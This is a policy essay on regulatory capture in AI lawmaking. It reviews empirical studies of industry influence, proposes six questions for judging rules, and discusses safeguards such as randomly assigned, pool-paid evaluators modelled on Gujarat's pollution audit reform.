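Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, think-tank employees and others who follow the subject. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. An example of agenda-setting is the claim that regulation would cause the United States to lose an arms race with China.

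Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point. They worried mainly that industry pressure would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One thought AI developers were not yet commercially successful enough to want such protection, which is no longer true of the leading ones. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

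These interviews measure influence as informed people perceive it. Showing people a list probably prompts them to recognise what is on it, and lobbying is easier to notice than a rule that officials never propose. Harm is also hard to measure, because the experts named 14 different goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but a critic who wants to show that regulation has moved away from the public interest would first have to choose among the other goals.

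In the 2026 paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool of 100 that their own experts had collected, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Two people labelled each article using 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying to exaggerating what a technology can do. Their initial labels matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set.

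Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection and 3% of those from Reuters, so the choice of articles made a large difference. Many of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. For example, a company that ignores copyright law may do a lot of damage, but it has not moved the law away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to quantify how much capture occurs. Their count measures how often journalists report certain conduct and arguments, so it cannot by itself support their conclusion that capture is an emergency.

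A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked for influence in official records. American agencies usually invite the public to comment when they plan a rule or want information. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 such requests about AI. They removed very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have cited a lot of it.

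| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

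The study measures the evidence people supplied but does not track whether it affected the final rules. A company may have more valuable information than it cites, such as unpublished test results, or may prefer to make its case in a private meeting. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so some firms may leave the detailed argument to their associations.

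In the conceptual paper *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argued that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, described the injustices that could follow and criticised several proposed remedies. This is a good reason to examine AI rules carefully, but a field vulnerable to capture can still produce rules that no company has distorted.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how a company's safety work can help it avoid regulation. For example, a developer might train a model on synthetic (computer-generated) data and argue that privacy law does not apply because the data describe no real person. Safety tests can also influence future laws. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to support legislation. In 2024, commenting on SB 1047, Amodei called the immaturity of the science a reason "not to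 legislate too prescriptively, too early."

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can revise its own test within weeks, while a legislature may need years to revise a statute. Yew and Judge explain how safety work could delay regulation, but they don't measure how often it has done so or what harm resulted. They also don't claim that the safety techniques fail or that companies necessarily adopt them in bad faith.

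None of this research estimates what an AI rule would have achieved if companies had not influenced it. That estimate would be needed either to prove regulatory capture or to rule it out.

### Six questions to ask about a rule

Historians may eventually find the documents that prove or disprove capture, but legislators have to decide much sooner. The cases suggest six questions that they can at least partly answer in time:

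1. Does the rule reduce a harm that someone can measure?
2. Does its cost fall mainly on small firms?
3. Could a more open rule, one that leaves more room for competitors, give the same safety, and does the firm resist it?
4. Does the firm support the clauses that bind it most, in private drafts as well as in public?
5. Do independent safety advocates and smaller rivals agree with the firm?
6. Can the regulator tighten the rule later?

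The clauses that "bind it most" are those that would most change what the firm already does. Parke-Davis asked in 1902 for standards that it already largely met. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that large AI companies might similarly want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors would have to spend money to match them.

The table applies the questions to the main rules and proposals from the earlier cases. "Unclear" means the evidence does not support an answer either way.

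| Rule or proposal | Reduces a measured harm | Cost mainly on small firms | Firms resist a more open rule | Firms support what binds them | Advocates and rivals agree | Regulator can tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine licensing, 1902 | Yes, contamination fell | Partly, though some small makers survived | No such rule known | Parke-Davis did, in private | Doctors did, small makers unclear | Yes, within limits |
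| Drug approval law, 1962 | Yes, ineffective drugs left the market | Yes | No such rule shown | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Drug review fees, 1992 | Delays fell, but safety may have suffered | No | Unclear | Yes | Patient groups wanted faster reviews | Only when Congress renews the fees |
| Refusal to sell drug samples to generic makers | No | Yes, on makers of copies | Yes | No | No | Congress had to act |
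| Banks' own risk models, 2004 | No, capital fell | No, but only large banks gained | Yes | No | No, small banks objected | Yes, slowly |
| AT&T's connecting boxes, 1969 | Probably | Yes, on rivals' customers | Yes | No, AT&T's own telephones were exempt | No | Yes, the FCC replaced the requirement |
| California's SB 1047 | Never in force | No | No such rule shown | Mostly no | Divided | Partly |
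| State disclosure laws, 2025–26 | Too early to tell | No | No such rule shown | Partly | Divided | Mostly by new legislation |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Too early to tell | Partly | No such rule shown | Partly, after lobbying to soften it | Divided | Partly |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Not in force | No | Not at issue | No | Many advocates objected | No |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Not in force | No | No such rule shown | Unclear | Anthropic's critics preferred it | Yes, with gaps |
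| Joint delays under the Schiff–Banks bill | Not in force | Depends on the limit | Amodei supports limits set by law | The bill would not bind them | Divided | No |

### Where the answers conflict

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because some questions detect barriers to competitors and others detect rules too weak to protect the public. AT&T's connecting boxes were a barrier, although they were strict and probably did protect the network. Anthropic's draft would have placed little burden on small developers, but it was weak because it limited officials' power over large ones. A critic who checked for only one of these problems would have approved either the boxes or the draft.

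A rule can be both useful and protective. The 1962 drug law apparently was, and Carpenter's model of the FDA shows that an honest regulator can produce this result. The sensible response is to look for a cheaper way for small firms to meet the same standard of evidence, since abolishing the standard would bring ineffective medicines back.

The most useful test is often whether a more open rule exists, because comparing the two separates the part of a burden that provides safety from the part that only hurts competitors. Certification showed that part of AT&T's requirement was unnecessary, and the CREATES Act of 2019 did the same for the refusals to sell drug samples.

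The column on measured harm has no useful answers for AI yet. Researchers can count the safety plans companies publish and the incidents they report, but neither count shows how many disasters were prevented. A rise in reported incidents might even mean that the reporting rule is working. Judgements about AI rules therefore have to rely more on the other columns, and should be less confident than judgements about rules for vaccines or telephones.

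The power to tighten a rule matters more when nobody knows how strict the rule needs to be, because an early mistake does less damage if officials can correct it. That power is a better reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft than any guess about Anthropic's motives. It also favours New York's law over California's on one point, the power of New York's new office to write reporting rules.

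### How each question can mislead

The companies being regulated may supply the measure of harm, and their choice affects how much harm is found. Under Basel II, risk looked low at banks that had estimated it themselves. An AI developer could similarly support a rule based on a test that its models already pass. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main measure of ethical AI, when it covers very little of the harm. The measure should therefore come from someone who does not profit from the result. Even then, it may miss the most serious harm, because a disaster that happens once in fifty years will probably not appear in five years of data.

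A rule can hurt small firms even if it exempts them, because customers may still prefer large suppliers, as websites did after the GDPR. A leading developer could therefore support a generous exemption if it expected customers to avoid small firms anyway. It might also support a threshold that its most promising competitor will cross next year. But a burden on small firms does not always mean that a rule protects large ones, since a small firm may be running the most dangerous operation in the industry.

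The search for a more open alternative can fail because nobody has invented one, as with telephone equipment in 1968. An incumbent can then honestly say that it knows of no alternative while doing nothing to develop one. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Nolan McCarty showing that regulators of a complex industry may favour it because they need its information, even when they are trying to serve the public. When no alternative exists, officials should ask whether the company will share its data with outsiders who want to design an open standard. A refusal would be informative, although there are good reasons to keep some data secret, such as instructions for attacking a network.

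Private support for a binding clause is better evidence than a press release, but a firm can fake it. A company that expects a leak can write its private draft with the public in mind. It can also support a strict bill that has no chance of passing, or praise a bill while its trade association fights it. Wei and colleagues report that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that the largest members may have more control over the associations' decisions. They also report that many companies sound much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

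A company's support for voluntary tests is weak evidence of how it will treat binding ones. The AI Now Institute notes that the industry cooperated with the federal AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement, but resisted SB 1047, which would have imposed duties by law. Still, opposition doesn't prove bad faith, because the clause that binds a firm most may be badly written. Critics should ask whether the firm proposed another clause that would protect the public equally well.

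Support from safety advocates shows that there is a case for a rule apart from the firm's profits, but the rule may still harm competition. Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists predicts that sincere advocates will support protective rules too, and the R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies can make a minority view look more common by funding researchers who already hold it. It is therefore worth checking who funds a rule's advocates, though company funding does not make their argument wrong.

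Support from smaller rivals is useful evidence for a rule because a barrier to competition would hurt them. But they also have their own interests, so a small developer might support a costly rule because it is exempt, or oppose a necessary one because its product is unsafe. The most convincing support comes from a rival that sells a similar product and would be fully covered by the rule. Support from customers and investors who speak for "start-ups" is weaker evidence. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has stakes in hundreds of AI companies.

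A legal power to tighten a rule may also go unused. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how procedural requirements and legal risks discourage American agencies from updating their rules, especially when technology changes quickly. A firm could safely support a broad power if it expected the agency to lack the staff or political backing to use it. The power could also become a barrier later if officials under an incumbent's influence tightened the rules mainly for newcomers. Checking how often an agency has used similar powers, and against whom, would help show whether the power is a real safeguard.

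Passing all six tests would be much harder than passing one, because faking them can become expensive. A company that accepts independent measurement, supports a clause that changes its own behaviour and lets officials tighten the rule has taken on real obligations. The public can benefit from those obligations even if the company supported them only to improve its reputation.

### The objection that every law burdens small firms more

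Salib, defending New York's RAISE Act, made the fair point that the objection about heavier burdens on small firms would count against every law. Salib considers complaints about vague wording and overworked regulators just as general. Both that bill and California's SB 1047 would have largely let companies choose their own precautions, a lighter burden than a list of compulsory measures.

The useful comparison is therefore between one rule and another that gives the same protection. Suppose a market has one large firm with $10 billion in yearly revenue and ten small firms with $50 million each, and legislators can choose between two rules:

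| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to the large firm | $20 million (0.2% of revenue) | $40 million (0.4%) |
| Yearly cost to each small firm | $5 million (10%) | $1 million (2%) |
| Total cost | $70 million | $50 million |
| Harm prevented | $100 million | $100 million |

Both rules burden small firms more, relative to revenue. But Rule B provides the same safety for $20 million less and costs each small firm a fifth as much. The large firm saves $20 million under Rule A, even before it wins any customers from weakened rivals. If it campaigned for Rule A after seeing both, that would be evidence of a protective motive. If Rule A were the only workable rule, the public would still gain $30 million from it, and the heavier burden on small firms would be a reason to help them comply rather than to repeal the rule.

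This answer works less well when legislators pass many rules. Ten laws that each cost a small firm 2% of its revenue take 20% in total, even if each was the best available when it passed. A legislature that judges every bill separately can therefore create a high barrier for small firms even though no single bill does. American legislators have largely avoided this so far with AI laws by copying one another's text and exempting nearly all small developers, but companies that sell AI for hiring or medicine may have to comply with many other laws.

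Dickinson would avoid the problem by having few laws for particular technologies, arguing that incumbents tend to shape such laws and that general law on fraud, contracts and injuries can already deal with most new dangers. The argument draws on centuries of alarm over inventions from the printing press to video games. General liability also makes it very easy for new firms to enter, since a firm that harms nobody doesn't have to file a safety plan or pay an auditor.

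But liability works badly when a firm can cause more damage than it can pay for. A start-up with $50 million in assets that causes a $1 billion disaster can lose only 5% of what its victims lose, so it has too little reason to be careful. Americans could already sue the maker of a poisonous medicine before the 1938 drug safety law, but this did not prevent about a hundred deaths from the medicine that led to the law. Many of the technologies in Dickinson's history, such as comic books and video games, could not have caused a comparable disaster. General law may therefore be the better choice for many uses of AI, but it offers weak protection against the catastrophes that the frontier laws address.

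## Design features that limit capture

Several 2026 AI laws and bills rely on outside evaluators, and a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator may look for a lenient one. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly report by a private auditor. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the formal safeguards were strict. The state pollution board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

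Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
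2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

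Towards the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
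| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the pool paid it, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system.

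About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

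A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for a good part of the fall, so its size is less certain than its direction. The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors would just pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work, and checks do little if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with more business. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

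Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants still pay, but the fee is fixed in advance and experts recheck the work, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

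### From factories to AI developers

An AI law could copy the assignment and payment arrangements fairly directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from developers and decide who evaluates whom. Participation would be voluntary, however, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled, independently managed fund, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors financing a shared project.

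Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that someone rate and assign evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the company's confidential draft bill that October would have let evaluators certify themselves.

The repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, the engineers measured the same pollutant at the same pipe with the same equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, so two honest evaluators could disagree about how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A bonus for agreement might then encourage evaluators to copy each other. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector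 reports it. Officials could occasionally give evaluators a model that researchers had trained to hide a dangerous skill, and pay more to those who found it. This would test only for the kinds of flaw that researchers had thought to plant.

The AI market also has far fewer firms on both sides. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluators, has twelve members. An evaluator may need months to learn how a developer works, and a new random draw every year would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits. A three-year term that neither side could end early would let an evaluator learn the job without having to please the developer to keep it.

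AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks that evaluators not be owned by an AI company, do other significant business with one, or receive pay that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's detailed standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Even an evaluator with outside funding cannot work if no developer invites it back. Removing that leverage would require a law that gives the assigned evaluator a right of access.

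The pollution results also show that honest reports change little unless someone acts on them. Even an honest audit in Illinois would cause no problems for a developer with a lax safety framework.

### Duties that grow with size and danger

A thorough evaluation may cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one. Suppose three developers each need a $5 million evaluation. Each could pay for its own, or a levy could divide the $15 million in proportion to the computing power that each used for training. If 10²⁶ operations of training cost $140 million, as in the earlier example for California's vetoed bill, the two methods compare as follows:

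| | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cost of training | $1.12 billion | $210 million | $70 million |
| Flat charge (share of training cost) | $5 million (0.4%) | $5 million (2.4%) | $5 million (7.1%) |
| Levy (share of training cost) | $12 million (1.1%) | $2.25 million (1.1%) | $750,000 (1.1%) |

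The public gets the same three evaluations either way, but the levy removes the small developer's disadvantage. Like the surcharge on large banks, it puts the heaviest burden on the firms best able to bear it.

But a small developer can also build a dangerous model. A start-up might spend $1.4 million (10²⁴ operations) training a model on virus genetics. A $5 million bill would put it out of business, while an exemption would leave the model unexamined. A levy lets the law require the evaluation based on what the model can do, but charge the start-up according to its size. Adding a fourth evaluation raises the levy from $1.5 million to about $2 million per 10²⁶ operations. The start-up pays about $20,000, and the large developer's bill rises to $16 million. The large developer would probably object to subsidising a possible rival, though it would also lose business if the rival's model caused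 a disaster.

Officials still have to find the dangerous small models. They could require a cheap screening test for any model trained on certain kinds of data, such as the genetics of dangerous viruses, and order a full evaluation only if the result was worrying. Screening will miss some models, especially when developers do not know or do not say what their models can do.

Computing power is also an unreliable basis for a levy. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many thresholds were set without "reasoning" models in mind. These models get much of their ability from further training after the first long stage, so a levy that counted only the first stage would encourage developers to move spending into the second. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which covers everything a large developer builds and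 how the company behaves. That would work well for regulating the leading firms but would miss the virus start-up, so a law would still need a separate trigger based on danger.

The depth of an evaluation can vary too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. A regulator could reserve the most expensive level for the most dangerous models, whoever makes them.

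### Standards that any developer can meet

A published standard lets a company show that its product is safe without needing a rival's approval, as Part 68 did for telephone equipment. The wording of the standard matters a lot to small firms. Suppose officials want models to refuse requests for help making a pathogen. They could require every developer to employ 20 full-time testers, which might cost $6 million a year. Or they could require a model to refuse at least 99% of a secret set of requests written by a public body. A small developer could meet the second standard with safeguards it bought or copied.

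The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has started a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data their developers have not seen, which makes it harder for a model to pass from memory, a problem Marcus had feared. Any model that works with the testing software and meets the programme's criteria can enter, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warns that the first version has few datasets and tasks, that good results may not carry over to other uses, and that publishing a result does not mean the government endorses the product. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill to establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

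The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that the work of defining "safe" and "tested" be funded only from outside the industry, and that it be kept separate from the evaluations in both organisation and funding. Public money does not solve the whole problem, because large companies can send many engineers to every meeting where experts draft a standard, and small ones cannot. Officials could pay the travel and staff costs of small developers and university researchers who take part. This would cost little compared with the harm a bad standard would do.

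A model can pass an outdated standard and still be unsafe. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A fixed timetable, such as a review every six months, would at least make it clear when a revision is late. But frequent revisions make developers redo some of their work, which is harder for small firms because they have fewer people to do it.

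### Outside groups with access to the regulator's information

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a third participant to regulation, alongside the regulator and the company, an idea they called tripartism. A public interest group, such as a consumer organisation or a trade union, would get access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

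Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to make capture harder by letting another group see what the regulator has overlooked and sue. A company that has won over the regulator then gains much less. The group might itself sell out or grow lazy, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. They also worried that a group determined to punish every fault would destroy useful cooperation between the regulator and a company that was trying to comply.

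American law lets a workers' representative accompany a government workplace safety inspector. The economist David Weil found in the early 1990s that unionised workplaces received more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher penalties than other workplaces. This is evidence of stricter enforcement, but it does not show that fewer workers were hurt.

For AI, the main obstacle is the need for secrecy. A full evaluation may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, and a group with many members could not keep that private. The regulator could clear a few representatives to read everything and let them publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter similarly says that evaluators should be free to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company employees.

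Groups that are really separate will also be hard to find. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how the Forum's members share staff and funders with AI companies and with charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Critics have already attacked some evaluators for these ties, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Shared funding does not make an evaluator wrong, but a watchdog from the same circle is likely to share the evaluator's assumptions about which risks matter and so miss the same things. A regulator could lower that risk by giving the role to two groups with different backers, such as a trade union and a university security laboratory.

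### Expertise inside government

Regulators who can't test a model themselves have to rely on someone else's results. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes early government attempts to build the ability to test models. In 2024 Britain's institute had about £100 million to spend until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Neither had the power to regulate. The paper also reports criticism that close relations with the industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

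Pay is an obstacle to recruiting AI experts into government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a government-funded research centre exempt from ordinary government hiring rules. The centre could compete with companies for the same people while staying independent of commercial interests. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, likewise told Newsweek that the country needs AI expertise that AI companies do not own (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

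Experts may then leave for the companies they used to check. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms where they might have hoped to work. The extra patents seemed to be of lower quality. But the prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, in a 2015 study. The results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers pursued cases harder to show future employers their skill, although there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

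The difference may depend on what the future employer wants from a new hire. A law firm that defends companies benefits from hiring a formidable prosecutor. An AI developer choosing among former evaluators might also want the most skilled one, but it would have more reason to hold a bad report on its models against a candidate.

The usual remedy is a waiting period before officials may join a company they have regulated. Bak-Coleman criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum's standard because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers that an evaluator is still considering. A good rule would have to cover all three. If a rule covers only current employment, an evaluator can negotiate a job during the evaluation and start it a month later.

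Strict limits can also drive away the people the government needs. An AI researcher may not join if they cannot work for any developer for two years after leaving government. The government could instead bar researchers for one year from joining only the companies they had evaluated, and pay their salaries during that year. At $250,000 a person, this would cost $5 million if 20 people left in a year, much less than the damage that a single seriously biased evaluation could do.

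### Federal rules that states can exceed

If a federal law sets a minimum, states can add stricter rules when it proves too weak, much as Illinois added audits to California's approach. A company that wants a weak rule would then have to persuade Congress and every state that is active on the issue.

The drawback of separate state rules is duplication. If ten states each required a slightly different $200,000 report, every covered developer would pay $2 million, which would burden small developers most. States can avoid much of this by accepting one common report and asking only for whatever is missing from it.

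Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" federal preemption (the overriding of state laws). The company's full framework says that Congress should not override state law unless it passes a federal system at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Even then, the override would cover only the specific functions Congress chose to take over, and judges would resolve any doubt in favour of the states. Within those functions, the framework would still let Congress bar states from setting stricter rules. That is safe only while the federal standard stays strong, and a later Congress could weaken it.

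An expiry date would help limit capture, but it matters which part of the law expires. Suppose a law requires evaluations and overrides state rules. If the whole law lapses after five years, companies could threaten to block its renewal unless Congress weakens the evaluations, because the alternative would be no federal rule. Drug user fees expire in this way, which gives drug companies influence at every renewal. If only the override lapses, the evaluations continue and the states regain their powers, so companies that want a single national rule have to persuade Congress that the federal system is working.

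Experience with expiry dates has been mixed. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, under which state agencies closed unless the legislature renewed them, and about 35 other states followed by 1981. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. A review is likely to be more useful if it covers one provision and legislators have relevant figures. For an AI law, the regulator could publish what each evaluation cost, how many serious problems evaluators found, how often a repeat check produced a different result, and how many new developers entered the market. Companies would object to publishing some of this, but the regulator could publish most of it as totals.

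### Competing private regulators

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and proposes a market of private regulators. The government would authorise and oversee several of them, each with its own standards and ways of checking that developers meet them. A developer could choose one and, if it met that regulator's standards, would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. The regulators could compete on cost and method, and the public would learn which approaches worked. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might breach antitrust law if they shared it directly.

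The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield earlier proposed "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must buy regulation from a licensed private regulator, and the government sets the results each regulator must achieve. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* combines elements of both proposals, in that the government sets the standards and developers choose whether to participate. Fathom promotes this model, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper.

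Private regulators might compete for developers by being lenient. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million to a developer, and two regulators offer the same protection. The strict one costs the developer $10 million in fees and required changes, and the lenient one costs $2 million. The developer gains $40 million from the strict regulator and $48 million from the lenient one, so it chooses the lenient one.

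Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. For example, the government could close lenient regulators and cancel the protection of all their clients. If the lenient regulator has a 20% chance of losing its licence, the developer's expected gain from choosing it falls to $38 million (80% of $50 million, less the $2 million fee), which is less than the gain from choosing the strict regulator. With these figures, the chance has to exceed 16% for the strict regulator to be the better choice. The government would therefore need to be good at spotting leniency, which requires much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

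Evidence from other markets supports the worry. Under Gujarat's old system, certified private auditors competed for business, and the competition produced cheap, false reports. Duflo and colleagues also cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. But the same economists found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge higher prices, which suggests that reputation had some value even there. An AI developer whose customers are banks and hospitals might likewise pay extra for a respected evaluator.

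Ball's plan could keep some of its advantages if developers did not choose their regulators. A public body could license several evaluators with different methods, assign them to developers at random, and give more work to those that found the most real problems. The evaluators would still compete, but to satisfy the public body rather than the developers. Developers would have less reason to opt in, however, so this version would probably have to be compulsory.

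### Where the features conflict

A regulator needs the power to stop a dangerous model quickly, but a government could use the same power to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei, as quoted by Stanton, wants a "well-defined administrative process." Such a process would guard against this abuse, but it would take time, and a dangerous model could do harm before it finished.

Requiring two bodies to agree before blocking a model would prevent some abuse but would also let more dangerous models through. Suppose each body judges every model independently and votes to block 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If both had to agree, they would block 64% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones.

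| Who can stop a model | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 80% | 10% |
| Either of the two | 96% | 19% |
| Only both together | 64% | 1% |

A law could use two of these rules in turn, letting either body suspend a model for ten days but requiring both to agree to extend the suspension. If the model earned $20 billion a year, a mistaken ten-day suspension would cost its developer about $550 million, so a hostile official could still use the first step as a serious threat. The government could pay compensation for mistakes, but that might make honest officials hesitate as well as hostile ones. The percentages hold only if the two bodies' mistakes are unrelated, which they would not be if one president appointed the heads of both.

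The Federation of American Scientists argues that two US Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Federation therefore wants private evaluators to do the technical work under federal oversight. This gives politicians less direct control over the findings, but it risks making the evaluators dependent on the industry.

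Other features involve trade-offs. Long assignments help evaluators understand a developer but give the two sides time to become friends. Restrictions on changing jobs protect impartiality but shrink an already small pool of experts. Officials with the power to tighten a standard quickly can also use it to favor an incumbent.

Random assignment has fewer of these drawbacks. It prevents a developer from choosing a friendly evaluator and an official from sending a hostile one to a company that has annoyed the government. Officials could still decide which evaluators enter the draw, so the accreditation criteria would need to be public and rejected evaluators would need a way to appeal.
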